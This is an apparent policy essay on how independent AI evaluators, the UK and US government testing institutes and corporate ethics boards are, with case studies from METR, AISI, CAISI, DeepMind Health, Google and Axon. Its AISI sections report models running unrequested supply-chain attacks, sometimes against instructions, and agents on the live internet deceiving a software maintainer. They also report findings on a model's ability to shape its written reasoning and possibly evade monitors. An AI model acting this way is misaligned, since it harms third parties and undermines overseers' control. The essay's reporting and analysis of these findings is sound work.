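Bak-Coleman gives three examples. A former OpenAI employee worked on METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, but the checklist did not list the earlier job. A co-author of a Transluce report on GPT-4o had previously consulted for OpenAI, which listed him as a contributor in its documentation for that model. During METR's November study of Anthropic, one evaluator was discussing a job with the company, while the checklist recorded no simultaneous employment.

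The second example is the most awkward, because the co-author was evaluating a model he had helped OpenAI assess. The third is less damning than it sounds, because Bak-Coleman's source is the disclosure section of METR's own report. METR seems to have disclosed the job talks even though the question did not require it.

A ban on former employees would make evaluators harder to recruit. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) points out that some of the necessary talent comes from AI companies, often with shares that the employees cannot yet sell. METR's chief executive said in an interview cited by Business Standard that the organization has struggled to hire enough researchers even with money available. But PNAS's rule requires only disclosure, which would not disqualify any of METR's researchers. The Forum could add a look-back period to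 the checklist immediately, and there seems to be no good reason not to.

Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 bars control by the developer under evaluation but not by its competitors. OpenAI could in principle control an evaluator that assesses Anthropic. AEF-1 would require the evaluator to disclose any shares that OpenAI held in it, but would not disqualify it. Such an evaluator might be too harsh, since a rival profits from a damaging report. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology have a rule for this kind of conflict on the panels that write medical guidelines. A panellist with ties to the maker of a competing drug or device may join the discussion but may not vote on the affected recommendations.

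The September letter largely closes this gap for embedded evaluators because its first condition rules out ownership or governance by any frontier AI company, not only the one being evaluated.

The third objection is that AEF-1 can miss conflicts of interest involving family and friends. It covers shares held directly by a spouse, an equivalent partner or a dependant. Bak-Coleman describes a hypothetical founder who gives his shares to his sister, leaves the company and starts an evaluation organisation with funding from their father's charity. The father had also invested in the company. None of the checklist's specific questions would reveal any of this.

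AEF-1's coverage of family members is not unusually narrow. The US Public Health Service's financial disclosure rule for researchers also covers only the researcher, spouse and dependent children. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors goes further and recognises personal relationships and rivalries as possible conflicts of interest.

AEF-1's general duty to disclose potential conflicts could still cover the sister's shares and the job offer. But the evaluator would have to recognise the conflict unprompted, and people are bad at this. METR's own policy, which Bak-Coleman quotes, includes a useful test. Staff write down the full details of a potential conflict and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read them would trust the assessment materially less. The founder in the example would clearly fail this test if he applied it honestly.

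Bak-Coleman complains that evaluators' donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Journals usually require authors to name their funders, but not to list what those funders own. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) make a related argument in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*. The UN panel named its donors but did not disclose amounts or conditions. They want itemised disclosure, but acknowledge that its absence is not evidence of capture.

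It is unclear which way such donors would push an evaluator. A donor with shares in Anthropic loses money if a report delays a release, but someone who gives to AI safety groups may hope for alarming findings. The question will matter more if Anthropic's founders start giving to evaluators. In January 2026 all seven promised to donate 80% of their wealth, without naming recipients. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* estimates that the pledge could reach $37.8 billion.

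The last objection is that AEF-1 cannot stop the hope of future access from influencing a current evaluation. This is the quasi-rent problem from DeAngelo's model. The comparison with journals gives the objection little support, because PNAS counts 48 months backwards from submission, so its rule would also miss an author's hopes for the following year. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the complaint more bluntly, describing evaluators as subordinates who depend on developers for access.

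Some evidence counts against the bleakest version of this argument. In May 2026 METR wrote that an Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion, and in October Anthropic gave METR the deepest access it has announced for any evaluator. But METR admitted that worry about discouraging future invitations had affected how it drafted the Hugging Face report. The letter's ban on retaliation would help only partly, because a developer can always give another reason for not renewing an agreement. A contract that guaranteed access for several years, whatever the findings, would help more than adding another item to the checklist.

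### Accenture, Goodfire and METR

The rules can treat an evaluator's ties to AI developers very differently, as three cases show. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, is in early talks about evaluating Anthropic. Accenture and Anthropic also run a joint business group that helps companies adopt Anthropic's models. Goodfire is assessing OpenAI, and Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025. METR is funded by donations and took no payment from OpenAI for its inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. The medical rule in the table is the cardiology associations' rule, applied by analogy.

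| Tie | AEF-1 | September letter | Medical or journal rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture's business group with Anthropic | Disclose, under the general duty | Forbid, if the business is significant | Discuss but not vote |
| Anthropic's investment in Goodfire | Disclose, if Anthropic still holds the shares | Disclose; forbid only if it amounts to ownership or governance | Discuss but not vote |
| AI investments that METR's donors may hold | Miss | Miss, unless METR considers them a potential conflict | Journals: disclose the donor, miss the investments |
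| METR staff's recent jobs at developers | Miss in the checklist | Disclose, if METR considers them a potential conflict | PNAS: disclose for 48 months |

Accenture has the clearest conflict of interest, because a harsh report on Anthropic could hurt sales that Accenture shares in. Koivula and Tlaie recall that Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing it, and overlooked signs of fraud. A partial defence, based on DeAngelo's model, is that Accenture has thousands of other clients and a reputation to protect with them, so losing Anthropic would hurt it less than losing access would hurt a small non-profit. That defence weakens as the joint business grows, and outsiders don't know how much that business earns.

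In Goodfire's case, the rule matters less than whether Anthropic has any control over the company, which, as Bak-Coleman acknowledges, the public announcements don't establish. A small passive stake would be little cause for concern, but a board seat would give a competitor some say over an organisation that monitors OpenAI's training runs. The cardiology rule suggests a sensible compromise, in which Goodfire supplies the measurements and someone without ties to Anthropic writes the conclusions. This would suit Goodfire's role at OpenAI, which is largely technical.

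Bak-Coleman worries about METR's donors, but Adan and colleagues treat philanthropic grants as resources the evaluator controls, because the funder cannot withdraw them at will during the funded period. They treat computing credits from a provider as only partly under the evaluator's control. By that measure, METR's free use of OpenAI's models makes it more dependent than its donors' gifts do.

Both concerns are valid, but they apply over different periods. OpenAI could cut off METR's access to its models during an inquiry. Donors are unlikely to interfere with a particular report, but over several years they help to decide which evaluators exist and which risks those evaluators study. Every source of money comes with some ties. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, said in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that the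 field needs a viable business model, but none of these rules provides one.

### How much an audit can establish

An evaluator could pass every independence test and still learn very little without deep, secure access to non-public information. Auditors need that access to check a developer's claims instead of repeating them. In January 2026, researchers proposed four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit can justify. They range from time-limited audits of particular systems (AAL-1) to continuous verification that would hold up even if the developer tried to deceive the auditor (AAL-4).

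According to the security firm RockCyber, the proposal recommends AAL-1 as the baseline for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report was far below the top level because it relied on Anthropic's good faith.

Deeper access makes an evaluator more independent in one respect, because an evaluator with the original records does not have to accept the developer's summary of them. But a developer will want a stricter confidentiality agreement, and probably a longer relationship, before sharing those records. The evaluator then has more to lose if the developer ends the arrangement.

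In its November study of Anthropic, METR described its access to internal data as "unprecedented", as NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports. METR reached conclusions that no outsider could have reached. But Anthropic's redactions made the work harder for others to check, as Sam McCandlish of Anthropic accepted in a statement carried by ETV Bharat.

An embedded evaluator may find twice as many problems as an outsider with an ordinary customer account. If it can publish only half of them and the outsider can publish everything, then in terms of DeAngelo's two probabilities, both tell the public about the same number of problems. The developer still benefits more from the embedded evaluator, because it learns of twice as many problems and can fix them. The public benefits more only if the developer does fix them or the evaluator can win better publication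 terms.

Adan and colleagues argue that access must come with control over priorities, methods, publication and continuity. They studied 12 African evaluation projects, where local researchers often designed the tests but relied on others for models, computing power or money. Control over design alone never gave them more than partial independence. The AEF-1 standard covers methods and the presentation of results but assesses one evaluation at a time, so an evaluator can meet it in full and still have no access to the next model.

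## Government AI institutes that test by agreement

Public funding would answer some of the objections to evaluators that depend on donations or do other business with AI developers. Britain and the United States each have a taxpayer-funded government institute that tests frontier models, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). As of late 2026, neither can compel a developer to hand over a model.

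### Agreements without a statute

AISI is a research organisation inside the British government. It receives models before release under voluntary agreements with the major developers, according to The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. AISI expanded its collaboration with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and announced one with Microsoft in May 2026. OpenAI calls its agreements with CAISI and AISI voluntary in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

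CAISI is part of NIST, which began measuring bias in facial recognition after Gender Shades. In May 2026, CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their agreements to fit the Trump administration's AI policy, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The article describes these five as all the major American labs, though Meta was not among them. It adds that CAISI had no permanent legal standing because Congress had not passed any of the bills that would provide it. A future administration could presumably close CAISI without asking Congress.

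Both governments have considered going further. In early May, reports said that the Trump administration might make review before release compulsory. On 3 August, the White House finalised a voluntary testing framework but disclosed neither the document nor a starting date (Wang, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, 2026). The framework was still unpublished in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). In Britain, AI minister Kanishka Narayan announced AI security plans on 12 October. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, said they created no new regulatory power and no obligation on developers (ITPro, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*).

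Developers nevertheless often supply CAISI with versions of a model that have weaker safeguards or none, so that it can measure what the model can do. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. In 2025 it found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. An intruder who combined the flaws with another kind of attack could take over the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI says its work with the institutes has led to real improvements, and it asks for a stronger CAISI in *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*. In Suchman's terms, CAISI has pragmatic legitimacy with OpenAI, which gets expert security testing from an institute that cannot block its products.

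CAISI did not say in its May announcement whether a developer can stop it from publishing a result. Its agreements allow testing in classified environments, so much of what it learns probably reaches only officials and the developer. AISI publishes more, both on its own website and in system cards, the documentation that developers release with a model. It generally leaves the policy conclusions to others. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which summarises two years of tests, is not intended to make recommendations, according to DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. (DSIT is the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.)

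### What ministers control

OpenAI offers to pay all its private assessors, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Neither government institute needs the money, so neither loses fees if its report annoys OpenAI. But ministers and their officials decide the institutes' budgets, purposes and even names.

Both institutes started in 2023 as "AI Safety Institutes". On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, renamed the British one the AI Security Institute. DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* says the institute would focus on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime rather than bias or freedom of speech. Kyle said its work would not change. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start, according to Computer Weekly's *Government renames AI Safety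 Institute and teams up with Anthropic*.

If they were right, the name change did little harm to the institute's scientific work. But a minister had announced which harms a supposedly independent tester would not examine, and its staff would now find it harder to justify studying bias in a frontier model.

In the same statement, the government announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI to help the economy grow, while its own institute was testing the company's models. AEF-1 would require a private auditor with such a deal to disclose it. Public funding does not remove this conflict of interest, because the government that pays the testers also wants investment and growth from the companies they test.

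The American institute dropped the word "Safety" from its name in June 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the change as a move away from regulation, but Tom's Hardware judged that the institute's core work, testing for cyber, biological and chemical risks, stayed largely the same. The international network of such institutes has also dropped the word, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

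The White House's influence over CAISI was more obvious in the spring of 2026, when Collin Burns lost his job as director after four days. Burns had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI and had given up his Anthropic shares to take the post. The Washington Post reported that White House officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic, with which the administration was in dispute. Removing a director with such ties can protect an institute's appearance of independence, but this removal also made CAISI look more dependent on the White House. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in March, and two lawsuits were unresolved in May. If CAISI then published a harsh report on Anthropic, many readers would suspect a political motive, however good the testing was.

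### The test of GPT-6 Astra

Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, AISI tested, among other things, whether it would attack targets outside its assignment. AISI gave it hard cybersecurity tasks in a simulation where other AI models imitated the internet, so the model could not reach any real system. AISI was looking for supply-chain attacks, which reach a target by corrupting software the target relies on.

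In AISI's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra pursued supply chain attacks against open source maintainers in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not say whether it could use the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they prohibited internet use. OpenAI included AISI's findings in the system card but left them out of its launch announcement, as Gooding notes in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

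On 28 September AISI published another evaluation of the pre-release Astra model, again in simulation. Astra completed an unrequested supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. AISI had switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters meant to block such activity. When AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed, local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally carried out complete attacks, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

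Astra often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes took this as approval even when it had noted that the reply was probably automated.

AISI's main reservation was that Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. That would make the result weaker evidence about real systems, but AISI also warned that other models had mistaken real systems for simulated ones before taking unauthorised actions. The comparison with Sol is also limited because the percentages count completed attacks, so part of the gap may be due to Astra being better at hacking.

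OpenAI's launch announcement, by contrast, gave the impression that the problem was solved. In OpenAI's own test, Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. This result and AISI's can both be correct, because AISI deliberately chose tasks on which earlier attempts had failed, and a stuck model is more likely to try to get round the rules.

OpenAI had the first AISI results when it released Astra. It added monitoring for misaligned behaviour wherever the public version uses tools, and that version refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes the new safeguards to Astra's abilities, the Hugging Face attack and the company's internal use of the model, so it is hard to credit AISI with them. The 29.2% figure came 25 days after the release. A day later, OpenAI added a section to the system card about always-on agents powered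 by Astra. It must have planned these agents earlier, but AISI's finding evidently did not make it hold them back.

### AISI's own agents on the live internet

AISI had already seen this kind of behaviour outside a simulation, in one of its own tests. On 28 July its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a research system. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, says the institute had run a cyber challenge 122 times across seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

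Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and deceive its maintainer, who rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but wrote that the margin between failure and success had been narrow in several cases.

AISI had deliberately left the agents connected to the internet, so they had not broken out of anything. It had also turned off the developers' cyber classifiers, as is common when testing the limits of what a model can do. It had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, and some of its instructions wrongly implied that the task had no legitimate solution. It had no monitoring designed to watch the test in real time. AISI admitted that it had once judged the risk of open internet access acceptable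 and had been too slow to reconsider as models improved.

AISI stopped the runs within an hour of the alert. It later notified GitHub, which hosted the software project, and other affected parties. It promised tighter network controls and live monitoring, and reported on its security changes on 1 October.

AISI deserves credit for having discovered the incident on its own and published an unflattering account of it. But it investigated itself and decided what to disclose, much as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face attack. It said it intended to have METR review the incident independently. By 26 October AISI had posted its own analysis of why Mythos 5 had behaved this way, but no review by METR.

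The episode does not settle whether AISI influences developers. AISI said it was investigating further with Anthropic and OpenAI. Its report does not mention any change that either company made to its models, and the clearest changes were to AISI's own procedures.

### Missing models and unfinished tests

Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 is the best-documented case of a model released without AISI having access to it. In a September letter quoted in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, AISI wrote that Anthropic had made clear when it released the model that no organisation outside the United States had access to it.

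Politico, citing two anonymous sources, reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* presents the block as fact. British ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access more widely, and nobody has shown that the request explains how Mythos 5.1 was treated.

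On 12 October Narayan announced that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, without naming them all. He was confident that access would continue, but conceded that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". If Politico's report is right, AISI needs the consent of both the developer and the American government, which can give CAISI first use of a model or exclude the British altogether.

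AISI had access to Astra but did not finish testing whether the model could evade developers' monitors. It completed four simpler tests. In one, Astra obeyed instructions about the form or content of its written reasoning in 93% of cases, compared with 48% for Sol. Another measured the hardest mathematics problems each model could solve without writing down any reasoning. AISI put Astra's limit at problems that would take a person about 31 minutes and Sol's at under 4 minutes, though it warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training.

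AISI concluded that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring. Finding out whether Astra could use them to get past real monitors required testing it as an agent, and AISI was unable to complete those tests before the system card came out. It also said that limited testing time had reduced the depth of its analysis. OpenAI had run its own agent tests and published some uncomfortable results, but readers had only the developer's evidence on the question where an outside check would have been most useful. OpenAI broke no rule by going ahead, since the arrangement was voluntary.

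### Advice to the likely victims

AISI's next prominent result shows what a government institute can do that METR cannot. AISI had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted weakness, and expected no model released in 2026 to break into it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. The median run took about 15 hours and cost $168.

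The network had automated protection but no human defenders, and AISI had again switched off the model's safeguards. A configuration mistake also gave the models an easier start than AISI intended, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

AISI published the result on 1 December. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli*, AISI had shared the findings with the prime minister before he said on 30 November that it was time to draw a clear line to keep people in control of AI. The National Cyber Security Centre, part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, told organisations to reassess their defences and to treat cyber-risk analyses from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. Few private evaluators could get a national agency to act on a technical finding so quickly.

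The model had already been on sale for two weeks. OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public version had stricter safeguards. The Centre sensibly advised possible victims to protect themselves, but it required nothing of OpenAI. Polo had raised a similar objection to the plans Narayan announced in October. She said a duty to report AI incidents was still only under consideration and might apply only to operators of essential services that suffer an attack, not to the companies that build the models.

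## Advisory boards at DeepMind Health, Google and Axon

A company can usually drop outside advisers it appointed with less trouble than ministers face in renaming AISI or cutting its budget, which they have to defend in public. DeepMind Health created a body of outside experts in 2016, and the police equipment maker Axon created one in 2018. In 2019 Google announced the end of an advisory council in an editor's note on the blog post that had introduced it. None of the three bodies had anything like the legal trust that protects Meta's Oversight Board, and none lasted beyond 2022.

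### DeepMind Health's reviewers

DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, opened a health division in February 2016 and announced a panel of nine Independent Reviewers at the same time. The division worked with British hospitals, mainly on Streams, an app that helps clinicians catch acute kidney problems. DeepMind chose the reviewers, and Julian Huppert, a former member of parliament, chaired the panel. DeepMind's co-founder Mustafa Suleyman said the company had wanted people "who could be angry and critical", a remark repeated in *Independent Reviewers release first annual report on DeepMind Health* (Suleyman and King, 2017).

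Hetan Shah of the Royal Statistical Society, in comments published by the Science Media Centre, praised DeepMind for giving the panel's reviewers "unfettered access" and their own budget without binding them to non-disclosure agreements. The reviewers met four times a year, could commission outside work, and published an annual report. Suleyman wrote his foreword to the first report before he had read it. In its second report, the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) included an outside firm's review of human factors, meaning how well a product suits the people who use it.

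METR's agreement with Anthropic allows some redactions, even though it was the most generous that either company had announced by late 2026. But DeepMind Health had fewer secrets to protect, because the panel was examining a hospital app and the contracts for it, not the design of a frontier model.

According to Mack's *Google's DeepMind Health independent review panel shares first annual report*, the panel's first report raised concerns about data privacy and security. It also criticised the National Health Service, which it called the world's largest buyer of fax machines. BloombergQuint's *Alphabet's DeepMind Should Clarify Profit Model, Panel Says* (2018) recounts that Britain's privacy regulator found that year that a hospital had illegally transferred patient records to DeepMind. Only the regulator could make that ruling, though the panel could criticise how DeepMind handled data.

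In June 2018 the panel said DeepMind Health should explain how it made its money, according to *Deepmind Health should be ‘more transparent about business model’* (Digital Health, 2018). *Independent review of DeepMind raises questions over company's business model, monopoly threat* (Lovett) reports that the panel also questioned the division's relationship with Alphabet, Google's parent company, and its potential to become a monopoly. DeepMind, which had appointed the panel, thanked the reviewers for their "robust challenges" in *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018* (King, 2018).

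Five months later, it was announced that Streams and its team would move to Google Health. The hospital trust Royal Free London explains the move as a way for the app to grow and support more doctors. The panel was attached to DeepMind Health, so it ended when the parent company absorbed the unit. The reviewers had just questioned how close DeepMind Health was to that parent company. Nothing suggests that Google moved the team to get rid of them, but a reorganisation can end an advisory panel without anyone having to argue that its advice was bad.

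### Google's nine-day council

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019 in the post *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019). Google asked eight people to advise on hard ethical questions about products such as facial recognition software, according to Time. The council was to meet four times a year but never met, so its terms of access and publication had no practical effect. Google did not announce any pay for members.

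Employees objected to two members. One was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. An open letter described her views as "vocally anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant", Fortune (2019) reported, and called for her removal. Nearly 2,500 employees signed it, according to The Week's *Why Google has dropped its AI ethics board*. The other was Dyan Gibbens, head of a drone company. Her appointment troubled employees who had already protested against Google's military work, according to Neowin's *Google kills off its AI ethics council just a week after formation*.

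Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher, declined his invitation within days, as AIwire's *Ethical Dispute Ends Google's AI Ethics Panel* (2019) reports. Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist on the council, defended her decision to stay. On 4 April Google ended the council, saying it could not function as intended "in the current environment".

The council had not given any advice, so its standing rested entirely on who its members were, and Google had picked them all. Political breadth is a reasonable aim, and James might have reassured conservatives who distrusted Google. But for the employees who signed the letter, including her discredited anything the other seven members might say. In Suchman's terms, the council lacked moral legitimacy with the people whose work it would have reviewed.

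Google closed the council rather than keep James and fight its staff, or remove her and anger her supporters. The council had no work under way that anyone would miss. Abandoning it so quickly would have been harder if it had a record of useful advice. The council might also have fared better if a few widely trusted members had chosen the rest, since critics could then have argued with those members rather than with Google.

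### How Axon's board worked

Axon makes Tasers and is the dominant supplier of body cameras to American police. When its AI Ethics Board first met, on 26 April 2018, about 40 civil rights and civil liberties groups sent the board an open letter saying that an ethics process would have "no legitimacy" unless it centred on people from heavily policed communities. Most of the civil liberties and racial justice advocates whom Axon had invited to join had declined, some because members had to sign non-disclosure agreements.

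The board nevertheless began its work, and reprinted the letter in full in its *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019). In the report, it conceded that its membership was not as diverse as it should be. By then it had eleven members, including lawyers, technologists and people with police backgrounds. Axon had chosen the first members, and the board suggested and ratified later ones.

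The board advised Axon but did not approve products. Each member could receive $5,000 a year and another $5,000 for each of the two full meetings, or $15,000 in all. Some declined the meeting fees or gave them to charity. Axon also paid $20,000 to the Policing Project, a non-profit centre at New York University's law school, towards staffing the board and preparing its report. The centre's director, Barry Friedman, sat on the board.

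Axon promised to consult the board before launching any product that raised ethical concerns, and to describe the data behind its algorithms. The board said it had always received the information it asked for, although Axon's staff spent so long presenting at early meetings that little time was left for discussion. Axon's employees could also take concerns to a board member who acted as ombudsperson, without fear of being identified, a protection that Apollo's terms at OpenAI do not give employees.

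The non-disclosure agreements covered products in development. Once Axon made a product public, members could discuss it freely, but if Axon abandoned it, they had to keep what they knew confidential. This protected Axon's plans but did some harm to the board's reputation, because the board could not take public credit if it talked Axon out of a product before it was made public.

### The advice on face recognition

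The board's first major subject was face matching, which compares a face on camera with a database of known people. It examined possible uses one at a time, starting with the benefits. Identifying drivers who had left their licence at home might spare them a trip to the police station, but the board did not know how often this happened. Finding people with open warrants could help catch violent offenders, but most warrants are for minor offences, and the databases have large racial disparities.

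In June 2019 the board concluded that face recognition was not reliable enough to be used ethically on body cameras. It said Axon should, at the very least, wait until the technology was far more accurate and worked equally well across races, ethnicities and genders. The board also asked Axon to commit to not developing face-matching products. Rick Smith, Axon's founder and chief executive, accepted the recommendation and said Axon would not sell such products for its body cameras "at this time", according to Complex.

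Axon gave up little by agreeing. Smith had said in August 2018 that the technology was not accurate enough, as Biometric Update's *Axon CEO says facial recognition not accurate enough for police body cameras* reported, and Axon had told the board that none of its staff were working on adding face matching to a product. The board probably contributed most by turning Smith's reservations into a public commitment, with written conditions that outsiders could later hold him to.

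The civil rights groups had asked the board to go further and declare real-time face recognition on body cameras unethical in all circumstances, partly because it would discourage people from protesting. The board left open whether the technology could ever be justified, and planned to return to the question if the accuracy conditions were met. Conditional advice was easier for Axon to accept, but the board might not be there to decide when Axon had met the conditions.

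### The Taser drone

In spring 2022, Axon consulted the board about a small trial of a drone carrying a Taser. Police would use it only where it might keep them from having to fire a gun. The board voted 8 to 4 against the trial. Because it knew Axon might go ahead anyway, it also set out the controls a responsible trial would need and began work on a public report.

On 24 May a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Smith announced that Axon was developing Taser drones to stop mass shootings. "Now is the time to make this technology a reality", he wrote, as quoted in *The CEO behind Taser proposed installing shock-drones to stop school shootings* (Barrett, 2022). Axon would install the drones in schools and other public places, surrounded by cameras that streamed live video. The board had warned against this kind of constant surveillance for years.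 Before the announcement it pleaded with Axon to hold back, but Axon ignored it.

Nine of the 13 members resigned on 6 June. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they wrote that Axon had bypassed its commitment to consult them and that many of them thought it was exploiting the shootings. Only eight members had voted against the narrower trial, so at least one of the nine who resigned had not. They could accept Axon rejecting their advice, as it had before, but not a far more sweeping plan announced without proper consultation.

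Axon paused the project. Government Fleet's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022) presents the pause as a response to the resignations, but Axon was under other pressure too. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had urged people to question Smith in a Reddit session, and it later thanked both them and the board. These events took place within about four days, so it is hard to say how much the resignations added to the public criticism.

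### Resignation as a sanction

A resignation hurts a company only if the company was benefiting from the adviser's presence. Axon had gained some credibility from nine respected specialists, who then resigned together and publicly explained why. Axon could have explained away one member's quiet departure much more easily.

The threat of resignation can work repeatedly, but only while the company believes it. Say a product is worth 10 to the company, which would lose 15 from a mass resignation. If its executives are sure the advisers will leave, they drop the product. If they think the chance is only one in two, the expected loss is 7.5 and they go ahead. Axon may have underestimated the chance of resignation, since each time the members stayed after it rejected their advice, it had a little more reason to think they always would. The members had good reason to stay, because advisers who resign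 over every disagreement soon have no influence.

Members who have resigned cannot threaten to do so again, and the company can replace them with people who are less likely to leave. If the chance of another mass resignation falls to one in five, its expected cost is only 3, and the company goes ahead with the next product worth 10. A resignation can still help advisers at other companies by showing those companies that boards sometimes do resign.

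When they left, the members gave up their fees and an "unparalleled view" of what policing companies were considering, which they had used to inform the public and lawmakers. They could still criticise products that Axon announced, but they could no longer influence those in development. That was a lot to give up for a pause that Axon could later lift without consulting them.

The members also needed public attention, and they got it because Smith had announced the drone idea himself during a national debate about school shootings. His announcement also left them free to explain why they resigned. If the confidentiality terms of 2019 still applied, they could not have explained a resignation over a drone that Axon was developing in secret.

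DeepMind Health's reviewers could not put pressure on the company over the move to Google by threatening to resign, because it was closing their panel. Acquisti gave up little by refusing to serve on Google's council, since he had no work or access to lose. His refusal attracted attention because the council was already in the news.

### A new council and a test in Edmonton

In September 2022 Axon combined what remained of the board with a separate group of community advisers to form the Ethics and Equity Advisory Council. Axon (2022) called the council independent but put one of its own vice-presidents in charge. According to Axon's *Our commitment to responsible innovation*, the council reviews a limited number of early products each year. Its annual report became part of Axon's broader Responsible Innovation Report.

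In one respect, the new council is closer to what the civil rights groups wanted in 2018. Its members have included a former prisoner who drafted a criminal justice law in his cell and a retired nurse who became an activist after her son died in a shooting. They may well understand the effects of policing better than a panel of professors does. But because a company executive runs the council, it is in a weaker position to oppose the company.

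Axon had bought a maker of military drones by September 2023, according to The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023). It also returned to face recognition. In December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras that could recognise people on two watch lists, with 6,341 and 724 names. About 50 officers wore the cameras during daylight but did not see the matches, which staff analysed later, according to the Associated Press.

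Smith described the test as research, not a product launch. In *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras*, posted on the day of the announcement, Smith (2025) wrote of 2019 that "we said no", without mentioning the board that had recommended that decision. He argued that the technology had become much more accurate and that Axon was proceeding with insights from its new council. He also said that testing outside the United States would help Axon prepare for later evaluations, including American ones.

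Accuracy was only one of the old board's conditions. The board also required that the technology work equally well across races. Axon had apparently not met this condition, since it told the Associated Press that distance, lighting and camera angle could still affect accuracy more for people with darker skin. The board also wanted open, democratic debate before any jurisdiction adopted face recognition. Alberta's privacy commissioner received the police's privacy risk assessment on the day the police announced the test. Friedman, the old board's former chair, said Axon should publish its evaluations and that police and vendors should not decide alone whether to use face recognition.

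The commissioner criticised the police for starting without a completed assessment and was still reviewing the project in April 2026, according to Taproot Edmonton's *Headlines* (2026). The Edmonton Police Commission had no objections. A researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab thought the project was probably the riskiest algorithmic surveillance programme she had seen in Canada, according to the lab's *Edmonton Police Trial AI Facial Recognition Bodycams* (2026). In November 2026, Axon's *Connected for Safety* (2026) still described the company's council to investors and customers as "independent".

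### Whether such boards are only for show

If Axon had wanted its board only for show, it would have followed the board's advice only when it had little to lose. Its response to the advice on face recognition fits this pattern fairly well. Axon might have held off on the technology even without a board, since its closest rival, Motorola Solutions, says it has also refrained from using face recognition on body cameras to identify people proactively.

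Other decisions are stronger evidence of the board's influence. The resigning members said they had led Axon to withdraw a new tool for collecting data from social media and to support laws on licence plate readers. Withdrawing a tool usually means abandoning work already done on it. The members had reason to present their years on the board as worthwhile, but they wrote this while publicly condemning Axon, so they had little reason to flatter it.

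The board therefore had some influence, at least when Axon's leaders were undecided or only mildly in favour of a product. It failed when Smith had publicly committed to an idea. That is a serious limitation, because an outside check matters most when a chief executive is determined to go ahead.

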